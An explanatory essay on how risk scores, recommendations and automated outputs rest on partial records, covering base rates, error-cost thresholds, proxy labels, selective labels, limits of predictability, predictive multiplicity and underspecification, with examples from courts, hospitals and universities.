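# Automated outputs as partial pictures of the world, and overtrust in the decisions based on them

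## Scores, recommendations and the people who act on them

An automated output is anything a computer system produces for a person or another system to use, such as a score, a class, a ranking, a recommendation, a text or a finished piece of work. Judges see risk scores before they decide whether to release a defendant before trial, hospital software warns of sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), and universities sort students by their chance of dropping out. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2019 estimate that over 60 percent of the US population lives where courts use such risk tools. Every output rests on a limited set of recorded facts, yet people and institutions often act on it as if it described the whole case. Overtrust means believing a system is more reliable than it is for the case at hand. People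 also make the opposite mistake and dismiss systems that would have helped them.

### One student, from record to consequence

In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) asked language models how likely a student was to drop out of university. The student was described as 27 years old, with an entry rank of 120 out of 200 and no scholarship, and had passed none of four courses in the first semester and none of five in the second. The description omits much that could affect the answer, such as an illness or a job with night shifts. It contains what a university happens to record. As Liu and colleagues point out, most institutions collect data to run their own affairs, and people only later try to make predictions from it.

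Someone must also choose the label, the recorded outcome that a system learns to predict. Dropping out is the construct, the thing the university wants to know about, and no single database entry corresponds to it. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) describes a commercial product, Navigate, whose label varies from school to school: enrolment until the next fall at one, graduation within four years at another, and graduation at any time at a third. Each is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the construct. A student who leaves for a year to earn money, then returns to finish, counts as a dropout under the first label and a success under the last.

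A model extracts patterns from the records of many past students and returns a probability for a new student. If the adviser's screen shows only a yes or a no, someone has to set a threshold, the score above which the software flags a student. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, treat this as a separate step after training and testing. The adviser then reads the flag, perhaps remembers the student, and decides whether to offer support. The meaning of the output can change at this point too. Suresh and Guttag warn that a judge may interpret a risk score in ways that its builders never modelled.

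Accurate predictions do not guarantee good outcomes. Liu and colleagues report a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University in which a data-driven advising programme raised graduation rates by 7 percentage points. They also report an observational study of Wisconsin's early-warning system for schools, which suggested weak effects or none. The pupils, the help on offer and the study designs all differed, so comparing the results cannot show what made the first programme work. But both evaluations measured what happened to students, which a test of the model alone would have missed. Decisions based on predictions also change later data, because a student whom an adviser persuades to stay is recorded as not having dropped out, however high the risk had been.

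### A thousand cases

Suppose a tool screens 1,000 cases for a property such as fraud, a disease or a future dropout, and 100 of the cases have it. The tool correctly flags 80 percent of those 100 and wrongly flags 10 percent of the other 900.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True cases | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Other cases | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 170 | 830 | 1,000 |

The 90 wrongly flagged cases are false positives, and the 20 true cases that the tool missed are false negatives. The base rate, which is the share of all cases that are true cases, is 10 percent here. The tool "catches 80 percent" in the sense that it flags 80 of the 100 true cases, but a reader may well take this to mean that a flag is right 80 percent of the time. The tool raises 170 flags and 80 of them are right, which is 47 percent.

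A flag still raises the chance that a case is true from 10 percent to 47 percent, and the absence of a flag lowers it to 2.4 percent (20 in 830). Overall accuracy is much less informative. The tool classifies 890 of 1,000 cases correctly, but a tool that never flagged anybody would classify 900 correctly.

The share of correct flags depends heavily on the base rate. If only 10 cases in 1,000 were true and the tool otherwise worked as before, it would catch 8 of them and wrongly flag 99 others, so about 7 flags in 100 would be right. Base rates do differ this much in practice. According to Wang and colleagues, the developers of the Public Safety Assessment, a pretrial risk tool, used 1.5 million cases from 300 US jurisdictions, and in some places that use the tool violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in those data. In a 1997 review of research on how people use automation,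 Parasuraman and Riley observed that false alarms commonly lead operators to neglect a system, and that the false alarms often arise because designers ignored the base rate when they balanced false alarms against missed cases.

Real systems can do much worse than the one in the table. An outside evaluation of the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used hospital warning system, found that it missed 67 percent of patients with sepsis even though it raised alerts for 18 percent of all hospitalised patients.

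### Prediction, recommendation, decision

A prediction is about what will happen, or what is already true but unknown. A recommendation is about what to do. A decision is what a person or institution then does. Each step needs something the previous one did not supply.

To get from a prediction to a recommendation one needs, at the least, the costs of the two errors. Let p be the probability that a case is true. Acting on a case that turns out not to be true has the cost of a false positive, so the expected cost of acting is (1 − p) times that cost. Holding back from a true case has the cost of a false negative, so the expected cost of holding back is p times that one. The two are equal when

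p = cost of a false positive ÷ (cost of a false positive + cost of a false negative).

Acting leads to a smaller average loss only when the risk is above this threshold. In the student's case, Yamin and colleagues assign a loss of 100 to unnecessary support and 1,000 to missing a coming dropout. The threshold is then 100 ÷ 1,100, or 9.1 percent, so a student with a 20 percent risk should get help. Swapping the two losses raises the threshold to 90.9 percent, so the same student should get none.

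Whether a tool is worth using can depend on the costs assigned to its errors. With the first pair of costs, the errors in the table cost 29,000 (90 times 100, plus 20 times 1,000), while flagging nobody would cost 100,000, so the tool is well worth using. If the two costs are swapped, the same errors cost 92,000, while flagging nobody would cost only 10,000.

Records of past students don't show how bad each kind of error is, so somebody has to judge that. The rest is then arithmetic, a point that *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (2025) makes about statistical decisions in general. *On Prediction-Modelers and Decision-Makers* (2023) goes further and places unfairness in the decision rule, since a prediction by itself does nothing to anyone. Separating prediction from decision this way is useful but slightly too simple, because whoever chose "enrolment until the next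 fall" as the label had already judged which departures matter.

In practice, a threshold often implies how much worse one error is than another, without anyone stating it. In *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event*, Dominitz and Manski (2025) discuss an American breast cancer guideline that recommended considering a preventive drug when a patient's predicted five-year risk of invasive cancer exceeds 1.66%. By the formula above, that threshold implies that a missed cancer is about 59 times as bad as needless treatment. Dominitz and Manski object to the common practice of using one threshold for everybody, because patients differ in what they stand to gain or lose. They also show that a threshold that would be best with a correct model can be a poor choice when the model is wrong. Liu and colleagues find it unclear how anyone chose the thresholds in a widely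 circulated matrix that turns Public Safety Assessment scores into release conditions.

A more open procedure is to show how the recommendation changes with the weight given to each kind of error. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) examines whether each donor kidney should stay in the standard order of offers or leave it. The study sets the weight of wrongly keeping a kidney in the standard order at 1 and reports results for seven weights of wrongly removing it, from 0.1 to 9. As that second weight rises, the threshold for staying falls from 91 percent to 10 percent. A kidney with a 60 percent estimated probability that staying is right would leave the standard order if wrongly removing it had half the weight of wrongly keeping it, and stay if the two errors had equal weight.

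The two-cost formula also assumes that the intervention helps. A student who has failed nine courses may be the most likely to leave but gain less from tutoring than one who has failed two. Liu and colleagues therefore distinguish targeting students by risk from targeting them by the expected effect of the intervention. Targeting by expected effect requires evidence about what happens with and without the intervention. They accept that an institution may have good reasons, such as need, to serve the students at greatest risk first, but they want it to make that choice openly.

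A system can issue a recommendation even when nobody has supplied the costs. Yamin and colleagues tested this on six small language models, of 2 to 12 billion parameters. In half of the test items, they replaced one or both costs with an irrelevant sentence of the same length, for example that the intervention takes about 45 minutes. The right response was to give the probability, name the missing cost and decline to decide. When asked for a direct answer, the models correctly identified which costs were present or missing in only 11 to 43 percent of items, which rose to between 85 and 99.7 percent after targeted training. Even when both costs were given, a quarter to a half of the untrained models' direct choices contradicted the probability stated in the same response. Earlier tests found the largest commercial models fairly coherent, though imperfect, so these numbers apply to the small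 models that organisations run on their own machines to save money or protect data.

A person usually decides whether to act on a recommendation, and may have information that the system lacks or may simply disagree. In one large pilot study, researchers gave randomly chosen caseworkers a tool that suggested the best employment programme for each jobseeker, but the caseworkers largely ignored it.

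### Trust and reliance

Researchers distinguish how people feel about a tool from whether they follow it. In *Trust in automation* (2004), Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or automated, will help a person achieve goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is what the person does. Trust makes reliance more likely but does not determine it. An operator may trust a system but lack the time to switch it on, or distrust it but use it because there is no alternative. Lee and See define overtrust as trust that exceeds what a system can do, and distrust as trust that falls short of it. Their examples include the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, who let it drift off course for 24 hours after the navigation system malfunctioned, and paper mill operators who rejected automated controllers.

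Overreliance is following an output when it is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting one when it is right. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) review 22 experiments that measure these behaviours. They argue that trust ratings cannot replace such measurements, because the ratings do not show whether people followed the right advice.

In the thousand cases, an official who accepts every output acts on 90 false flags and leaves 20 true cases alone. That makes 110 instances of overreliance, yet the official is still right 89 percent of the time. A colleague who dismisses every flag avoids the 90 false alarms but also discards the 80 correct flags. Neither can tell good outputs from bad. That would require following correct flags more often than false ones, and a general readiness to accept or refuse outputs does not help with that.

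The same people sometimes rely too little on AI advice and sometimes too much. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answered questions with help from two AI systems. They failed to use correct advice in 3.9 percent of the cases where it would have helped (underreliance), and wrong advice misled them in 1.7 percent of the cases where they had started out right (overreliance). Underreliance rose to 64.5 percent when one AI confirmed a team's wrong answer, and overreliance rose above 10 percent when both AIs agreed on a wrong answer.

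Researchers disagree about whether overreliance or underreliance deserves attention first. *The Decision to Verify* (2026), on chatbots used to search for information, argues that underreliance can do as much harm and has been studied too little. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) treats overreliance as the more serious error in clinical work, where a confident mistake may lead to a wrong dose and caution is usually safe. That argument is convincing for a chatbot that suggests doses but much weaker for a sepsis alarm, where ignoring a correct alert looks cautious but leaves a sick patient untreated.

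### From cockpits to language-model agents

Concern about these errors began with machines such as automatic landing systems, and Parasuraman and Riley called overreliance on such equipment "misuse" and neglect of it "disuse". Clinical software and public administration later raised the same problem with outputs that described people. In *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, Romeo and Conti (2025) reviewed 35 studies with 19,774 participants on automation bias, the tendency to let an automated cue replace one's own search for evidence. They named healthcare, law and public administration as the fields at stake. Language models have since widened the problem. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) note that a model's text can be partly right, or concern matters with no agreed answer, and that its fluency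 makes errors hard to spot. In one case, lawyers filed a court brief citing six decisions that a model had invented. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues also count it as overreliance when a person delegates a task they should have kept. This matters most with agents, AI systems that use tools to carry out a task over many steps, because the person may see only the finished work and not the choices that led to it.

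Ibrahim and colleagues used three language models to look for such failures in 1,339 reports from the AI Incident Database. They counted an incident only if all three models classified it as a case of people relying on a system without adequate checking. The number of these incidents grew between 2015 and 2025 as AI spread, but their share of all reported incidents stayed steady. Rejecting good advice seldom leads to an incident report, so the count doesn't measure how common underreliance is.

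## What a statistical system leaves out of the world it describes

Some errors enter an output before anyone relies on it, because every computer system works from a simplified model of its subject. On 5 October 1960, the American missile warning station at Thule, Greenland, reported a large number of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The people who met to assess the threat did not believe the report, because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York, international tension was fairly low, and the warning system was new. The station had picked up radar signals reflected by the rising moon, which the system's designers had not foreseen.

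In *The Limits of Correctness*, the philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith (1985) argued that a mathematical proof that the program was correct would not have prevented the alarm. Designers first create a model by deciding which objects and properties matter. They then use the model's terms to write a specification, which describes the behaviour they want, and a program, which produces that behaviour. A "proof of correctness" shows that the program meets the specification. Smith preferred to call this "relative consistency", because the proof shows only that two descriptions based on the same model are consistent, not that either matches the world.

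Even a simple specification can miss its purpose. Suppose it asks for two numbers whose product is a given number, and the program answers 1 and 14 when given 14. The program is provably correct, but its author wanted 2 and 7. A better-written specification would fix this, but it would not have prevented the fault at Thule, where the designers' model left out the moon. A simulation would probably have missed that fault too, since it would have used the same model.

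Unlike the programs Smith discussed, statistical systems are shaped by data as well as by their designers' assumptions. Developers usually test them on cases held out of training, and this can expose mistakes that a proof would miss. But the held-out cases normally come from the same records as the training data, with the same labels and gaps, so a system can do very well on them and still be wrong about what its users care about.

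### A measurable stand-in

Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, use tools from the social sciences to examine how a measurable proxy is substituted for an unobservable construct. Nobody can observe socioeconomic status directly, so a researcher might use income instead. That choice assumes a particular relationship between income and status, which doesn't hold for an artist with a large fortune and a small income.

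Jacobs and Wallach would test such assumptions by checking a measure's reliability and construct validity. A measure is reliable if it gives similar results when the construct has not changed. They cite a New York teacher with 26 years of experience who scored 6 out of 100 on a measure of effectiveness one year and 96 the next. Construct validity, which they divide into seven aspects, is whether the measure captures what it is supposed to.

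| Aspect of validity | Question |
|---|---|
| Face | Do the results look plausible? |
| Content | Does the measure cover the whole construct and nothing else? |
| Convergent | Does it agree with other, well-validated measures of the construct? |
| Discriminant | Does it also pick up some different construct? |
| Predictive | Does it predict related facts that its builders did not use? |
| Hypothesis | Does it support what researchers already know about the construct? |
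| Consequential | What happens when people use it? |

A measure can agree closely with similar measures and still capture its subject poorly. COMPAS, a risk score that American courts use, defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years. This definition counts false arrests and omits every crime that doesn't lead to an arrest, so it doesn't accurately capture reoffending. The score would probably still agree with other risk scores, because many of them use arrests too.

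Sometimes the trouble lies in a detail as small as a date. Britain's Universal Credit benefits system counted income over a rolling month, so someone who received £1,000 on 30 March and another £1,000 on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month and lose benefits. (Australia's Robodebt scheme made a related mistake by averaging annual income.)

A well-documented failure of a proxy comes from American health care. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied a commercial tool that selects patients for programmes offering extra nursing and appointments to people with complex health needs. The tool used a year of insurance claims, excluding race, to predict each patient's total medical costs in the following year. At the hospital they studied, patients above the 97th percentile of the score qualified automatically, and the software referred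 those above the 55th to their doctors for consideration.

Obermeyer and colleagues compared the tool's scores with the later costs and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. Black and White patients with the same score had similar costs. At the median score, costs were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. But Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Blood tests and blood pressure readings also showed more severe illness among Black patients with the same score.

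Unequal spending explains the difference. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year than white patients. All the patients had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues point to other barriers to care, such as transport, work, childcare and distrust of doctors. An accurate forecast of spending therefore understated how ill Black patients were.

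To gauge the size of the effect, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the automatic cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of those selected rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. The researchers then tested a remedy that a developer could use, which was to train new models on different labels. Black patients made up 14.1 percent of the top 3 percent in a model that predicted total cost, and 26.7 percent in one that predicted active chronic conditions. The second model was somewhat worse at finding expensive patients. Its top group accounted for 12.1 percent of all costs, compared with 16.5 percent for the cost model.

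Doctors, who could see more of each patient's history, corrected little of this. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 percent were Black, compared with 18.3 percent in a simulation that drew patients at random from each score band. Obermeyer and colleagues count the difference as a small correction, but chance could easily produce a difference of that size.

Cost had some justification as a label, since the programmes were partly meant to save money. The number of chronic conditions is also a proxy, because it includes only those a doctor has diagnosed. If Black patients were diagnosed less often, the true gap in health was larger than the one in the study.

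### Outcomes that nobody observed

A label can also be missing, often because of an earlier decision. A court learns whether a defendant will return for trial only if it releases them, and a bank learns whether an applicant will repay a loan only if it grants one. Researchers use the term "selective labels" for data in which past decisions determine which outcomes are recorded.

Suppose 200 defendants have identical records. In court, the judge notices that 100 of them have a relative or employer who will make sure they come back, a fact no database contains. The judge releases those 100 and detains the rest.

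| | Released | Detained | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Would miss court if released | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Share | 10% | 40% | 25% |

The data include only the first column, the released defendants. A model trained on them will give everybody with this record a 10 percent risk, and a test on held-out cases will produce the same figure because those cases are also released defendants. If the court then follows the model and releases all 200 people, 50 will miss their hearings, rather than the 20 the model predicts.

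The size and direction of the error depend on how the judge chose. If the judge had relied on impressions unrelated to the risk, the released defendants would have resembled the detained ones, and the data would have given roughly the right rate. Where courts assign cases to judges at random, researchers can learn more by comparing strict judges with lenient ones, who release some defendants a strict judge would detain. But the comparison gives them no information about defendants whom every judge would detain.

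The problem can be harder to see in medical records, because an untested patient may appear in them as healthy. If doctors test 200 of 1,000 patients and find 60 cases of a disease, while 20 untested patients also have it, the records show a rate of 6 percent when the true rate is 8. A model trained on these records will underestimate the risk for the kind of patient doctors seldom test.

Researchers can rarely look up the missing outcomes. Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues (2026), in *Births are difficult to predict*, could because they linked a Dutch survey to the national population registers. They wanted to predict who would have a child between 2021 and 2023. Among survey participants whose outcome was already known, 22 percent did. When they added the missing outcomes from the registers to the training data, the share fell to 15 percent, so the people whose outcomes had been missing had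 children much less often than the others.

### Facts that nobody recorded

The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the classic example of a missing fact in a 1954 book on clinical and statistical prediction. A formula gives a high probability that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, but someone who knows that the professor has just broken a leg should ignore the formula. At Thule, the missing fact was Khrushchev's visit to New York, which made an attack much less likely but which the warning system could not take into account.

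A broken leg is an unusually good reason to depart from a formula that predicts whether someone will go to the cinema. Anyone can verify the injury, it will almost certainly keep the person at home, and it is too rare for a formula based on past evenings to include. Most special circumstances are less clear, and Meehl warned against treating them all as equally good reasons to depart from the formula.

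For example, suppose the formula predicts a visit on each of 100 evenings and is right on 90 of them, and an observer overrules it on 10. If the professor stays at home on 8 of those 10, the observer raises the number of correct predictions to 96. If the professor stays at home on only 3, the number falls to 86. The observer improves on the formula only by being right in more than half of the exceptions, and experiments would have to show how often people manage that. Smith saw the same difficulty in the design of large systems. People who are able to intervene can correct the system's mistakes, but they can also make their own, as operators did in the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant.

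### Outcomes that the records cannot predict

Recording much more may not solve these problems. In the Fragile Families Challenge, participants used data from a study that had followed several thousand children born in large American cities around 2000 and had interviewed their parents, carers and teachers. They received 12,942 variables from the years between birth and age 9, and tried to predict six outcomes at age 15, including school grades and material hardship. According to *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020), 160 teams built models, and the best predictions were only slightly better than those of a simple benchmark, a linear regression on four variables.

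The Challenge scored predictions by

R² = 1 − (the model's squared error ÷ the squared error from predicting the average for everybody).

A perfect model scores 1, and a model that does no better than predicting the average scores 0. The best model for grades scored 0.19, which means it removed 19 percent of the squared error. Its typical error was still about 90 percent as large as if it had predicted the average grade for every child.

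Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024) interviewed 73 people in 40 of the families for a follow-up study, *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*. They deliberately included many children whose grades were much better or worse than the best model had predicted, and the main interviewer did not know which children these were. They divide a model's expected squared error into two parts. "Irreducible error" is the variation in outcomes among people with identical records. "Learning error" comes from the difference between the model's prediction and the true average outcome for those people.

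The interviews suggested several reasons why children with the same record end up with different grades. Some events came too late to be in the data. Bella's father died after she was 9, her mother became depressed, and Bella eventually left school. Charles, who attended an online school, spent one term working in the basement, where he often played video games. The model had predicted an average grade of 3.15 on a scale from 1 to 4, and he reported 1.75 for that term. Other facts could have been recorded, but nobody had asked about them. Lola did better than predicted, perhaps because an elderly neighbour got her ready for school every morning and her grandparents found her a better school. Some answers were too coarse. Hennessey had said in the survey that she was "not very close" to her mother, which was the lowest option available but didn't convey the physical fights and calls to the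 police at home.

These accounts are plausible, but people gave them years later, and other children whose fathers died may have kept their grades up. The interviews did not reveal a short list of extra questions that would have made the predictions much better. Adding variables can reduce the variation among people with identical records, but it also leaves fewer people from whom to estimate each average. Even if each of the 12,942 variables had only two values, there would be 2 to the power of 12,942 possible records, far more than the number of people who have ever lived.

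The six outcomes might have been an unlucky choice, so Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset*, used the same study to predict 484 outcomes at age 15, training up to 15,160 models for each. The median R² was 0.03, and for 31 percent of the outcomes the selected model did no better than predicting the average. The median gain in R² over a model with a single variable was only 0.01. Some outcomes were much easier to predict, such as whether the child's parents were married to each other (0.63), the child's height (0.62) and household income (0.53). These models predicted six years ahead and were trained on at most 2,121 families, whereas tools in social services often predict only weeks or months ahead and may be trained on data from far more people. The results are a reason to test such tools, but they do not show that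 the tools fail.

The Dutch study of births is relevant to the question of sample size. Sivak and colleagues ran a contest with 147 researchers to predict births, using survey data on 1,382 people and registers covering about 6 million. They scored the models by F1, which combines the share of actual births that a model predicts with the share of its predicted births that happen, and equals 1 for a perfect model. The best survey model scored 0.76 and the best register model 0.59. Births were more common in the survey sample, which favours the survey model, but the register model still made larger errors when both models predicted outcomes for the same people.

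The survey asked people whether and when they intended to have children. A model that used only those answers scored 0.64, better than most of the models in the survey contest. The register's records on millions of people did not make up for the lack of that question. Training the register model on more than about 100,000 people brought little further gain.

Chance also limits how accurate predictions can be. Sivak and colleagues simulated the randomness of conception, pregnancy loss and contraceptive failure, and estimated that even an ideal model would score between 0.86 and 0.94 on the survey data. The best model scored well below that range, so better data and methods could improve predictions, though some of the gap may be due to kinds of chance the simulation omitted.

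Yan and Rahal (2024), in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, object to calling any outcome unpredictable. They argue that an outcome can only be called hard to predict from particular information, and that nobody can know what future data and methods will achieve. *Large language models predict cognition and education* gives them some support. It reports that models given essays by members of a British cohort born in 1958 predicted the writers' cognition and education about as well as genetic data or expert assessment did, or better. The dispute with Lundberg and colleagues is partly about wording, because Lundberg and colleagues also define irreducible error relative to the available variables and accept that new variables could reduce it. In either case, an official has to decide using the information available at the time.

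### What a group's frequency says about one person

A prediction about an individual is an estimate for a group. If a model gives a student a 20 percent risk of dropping out and its probabilities are accurate, about 20 of every 100 students with that score will drop out. A university that advises hundreds of them can plan on that basis, but it can't tell from the score which students will leave.

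Differences between groups can be real and well measured even when individual outcomes are almost impossible to predict. *Structured Inequality, Uncertain Lifespans* used social and demographic data to predict how long people would live, and its best model reached an R² of 0.013. Most of the model's predictions fell between 76 and 82 years, though some people in the data died much earlier and others lived much longer.

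A person also belongs to many groups, and the same outcome can be more common in some than in others. Suppose 1,000 students share the same university record and 200 of them drop out. The university does not know that 200 of the 1,000 work night shifts, and that 120 of these drop out, compared with 80 of the other 800. A student who works nights therefore belongs both to a group with a 20 percent dropout rate and to a smaller group with a 60 percent rate. Philosophers call the problem of choosing between such groups the reference-class problem. Checking the 20 percent figure against outcomes cannot settle the choice, because both rates are correct for their groups.

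The philosopher Hans Reichenbach proposed estimating a person's chances from the narrowest group for which reliable statistics exist. This is sensible but leaves much to judgment. Each added detail makes the group more like the person but also smaller, until it contains only that person and provides no meaningful frequency.

*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* (Toma and Yusupov, 2026) accepts that a model can estimate an individual patient's risk, but argues that population statistics cannot supply the certainty that a diagnosis often demands, so clinical judgment must bridge the gap. Population statistics cannot supply that certainty, but neither can a doctor's judgment, which also draws on earlier patients. A decision does not always need certainty either, because a sufficiently accurate probability, together with the harm each of the two possible errors would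 cause, is often enough to choose a treatment.

### When an omission matters

Smith did not regard partiality as a defect peculiar to computers. A model of how a patient absorbs a drug includes body weight and ignores taste in music, and it is useful because it leaves so much out. Human thought is selective for the same reason, since a doctor or judge who tried to consider everything about a case would never finish. An omission therefore counts against a system only if it matters for the decision at hand.

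Whether a missing fact matters depends on the decision being made. In the example of students who work nights, the record alone implies a 20 percent risk. The risk would be 60 percent if the university learned that the student worked nights, and 10 percent if it learned that the student did not. All three figures are above the 9.1 percent threshold that follows from Yamin and colleagues' costs, so the university should offer support in each case. If support were expensive enough to justify it only above 50 percent, knowing this fact would change the decision for the 200 students in every 1,000 who work nights.

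An omission does more damage when it pushes the output in one direction for a whole group. Charles's term in the basement made one prediction wrong. In the hospital study, the missing information about access to care repeatedly lowered Black patients' scores, and averaging over more patients would not have removed the error. Obermeyer and colleagues found this error by comparing the scores with blood tests and diagnoses, and would have missed it if they had checked only costs.

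Both of these tests require someone to suspect what is missing. Toma and Yusupov recommend a second program that warns doctors when a patient differs from those in the training data. It can help with a rare combination of recorded features, but it cannot react to a fact missing from the records, such as the broken leg. People can sometimes supply such facts if they have the time and means to find them. Smith therefore objected to plans for computers to decide within seconds whether to launch nuclear weapons, and objected just as much to giving a person the same few seconds.

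## How design choices and errors shape the output

Two teams working from the same incomplete records can build systems that treat the same person differently. Some differences come from deliberate choices, such as where to set the threshold. Others come from accidents in training, moving the system to a new hospital, or the effects of its own earlier outputs.

### One score, two recommendations

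The threshold formula in the student's case counted only the costs of errors. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives a more general version, in which correct decisions can also have costs or benefits. C_FP is the cost of a false alarm, C_FN the cost of a miss, C_TP the cost of acting on a true case, and C_TN the cost of rightly leaving a case alone. Comparing expected costs as before shows that acting is cheaper when the probability that a case is true exceeds

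(C_FP − C_TN) ÷ [(C_FP − C_TN) + (C_FN − C_TP)].

If correct decisions have zero cost, this reduces to the earlier formula, C_FP ÷ (C_FP + C_FN). The threshold is then 10 percent if a false alarm has a cost of 1 and a miss has a cost of 9, and 50 percent if the two costs are equal. Action is therefore warranted at a score of 30 percent only in the first case.

An output that gives only a class, such as "high risk", depends on a threshold. Elkan points out that standard learning methods are designed to maximize accuracy, which amounts to using a threshold of 0.5. Unless someone changes the threshold, the system counts a miss and a false alarm as equally bad.

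The right threshold can also vary from case to case. In Elkan's example of card payments, refusing a fraudulent payment earns the bank $20 because it may prevent further fraud, and refusing a legitimate one loses $20 because it annoys the customer. Approving a legitimate payment earns 2 percent of the amount, while approving a fraudulent one loses all of it. By the formula above, the bank should refuse a $100 payment when the probability of fraud exceeds 15.5 percent, and a $1,000 payment when it exceeds 3.8 percent. At a 10 percent probability of fraud, it should approve the smaller payment and refuse the larger one, even though the larger one is probably legitimate.

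Builders can distort scores when they prepare the training data. If true cases are rare, they often delete or duplicate records until half the training cases are true. The resulting scores suit a population in which half of all cases are true. Elkan shows how to correct them. For a model trained on balanced data, the correction multiplies the odds by b ÷ (1 − b), where b is the share of real cases that are true. If that share is 10 percent, a score of 80 percent, or odds of 4 to 1, becomes odds of 4 to 9, a probability of about 31 percent. With a threshold of 50 percent, the correction changes the decision from acting to not acting. It works only if both true and false cases look the same in the training data as they do in the real population.

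### Equally accurate models that disagree

Even after builders have fixed the data and the threshold, many models may fit about equally well but give conflicting predictions about individuals. Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun (2019) call this "predictive multiplicity" in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*. Their example has 100 cases described by two yes-or-no features. The outcome occurs only when exactly one feature is present. A linear model, which adds up points for each feature, cannot represent this pattern.

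| Feature A | Feature B | Cases | Outcome | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 25 | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| No | Yes | 25 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Yes | No | 25 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | Yes | 25 | No | Yes | No | No | No |

Each model classifies 75 of the 100 cases correctly, and no linear model does better. Yet any two of these models disagree on 50 cases, and for every case, at least one model outputs "yes" and another outputs "no".

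Marx and colleagues measured how often models with similar accuracy make different predictions about the same person. Using 5,380 records from the COMPAS data, they fitted the most accurate linear model they could find for predicting a new arrest. It was wrong about a third of the time. They then compared it with rival models whose error rate was at most one percentage point higher. Switching to a single rival could change 17 percent of the predictions, and 44 percent of people would get a different prediction from at least one rival. Across eight datasets on reoffending and missed court dates, the share of people who would get a different prediction from at least one rival ranged from 4 to 53 percent. In the data on violent reoffending, that share was 72.9 percent for African-Americans and 37.2 percent for white people.

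These figures describe the worst case, because the researchers searched all possible linear models for disagreement. When they trained 1,100 models with a standard method and varied only its settings, the figures for the COMPAS data fell from 17 to 7 percent and from 44 to 10 percent. These lower figures are probably closer to what a builder would see when adjusting one method, but the smaller search left out builders' choices of features and model type.

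The more accurate two models are, the less they can disagree. When they give different answers to a yes-or-no question, one of them is wrong, so the share of disagreements cannot exceed the sum of their error rates. Two models that are each 95 percent accurate can disagree on at most 10 percent of cases, while two that are each 67 percent accurate can disagree on up to 66 percent. Multiplicity, in which similarly accurate models give conflicting predictions, is therefore most troublesome where outcomes are hard to predict, as in much of social policy.

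Matching yes-or-no predictions can also hide differences in the risks that models estimate. In a constructed example in *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022), two models classify every case identically but estimate one person's risk at 9.3 and 40 percent. If the threshold for action were 10 percent, only the second estimate would lead to action.

A builder could break the tie with another goal, such as equal accuracy across racial groups, but when Marx and colleagues did this, they still found 102 competing models. They recommend reporting multiplicity alongside test error and suggest that an institution might give people the more favourable prediction when good models conflict. That would be easier to defend for a small grant than for the release of someone who may be violent.

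### Differences that ordinary tests miss

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified when it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out test cases. This causes problems when those models behave differently on new kinds of cases.

In one experiment, researchers trained 50 copies of an image classifier on the same data with the same code, changing only the random seed, a number that determines the random choices made during training. The copies were almost equally accurate on standard test images, with a mean of 75.9 percent and a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, mean accuracy fell to 19.7 percent and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. Pairs of copies disagreed on 24.5 percent of standard images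 and on 50.9 percent of photographs that showed the same kinds of object in less usual settings. Some of the added disagreement was to be expected because the copies made many more errors on these photographs, but their accuracies on them also differed by more than chance would readily explain.

D'Amour and colleagues found a similar pattern in a system that detects eye disease in people with diabetes. Ten copies differed only in the random starting values for the last stage of training. Their accuracy varied more on images from a camera type absent from the training data than on the standard test. Two copies gave about equally reliable probabilities for the four familiar camera types but differed markedly on the new one. A clinic that bought the new camera could not have told from the original test results which copy it had.

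Some failures on new cases are of a different kind. One skin cancer classifier relied on the ink marks that doctors draw around suspicious lesions. The marks helped predict the labels, so other accurate models trained on those images would tend to use them too. Comparing several copies can expose underspecification, but it would not expose a fault they all share.

### A sepsis alarm in a new hospital

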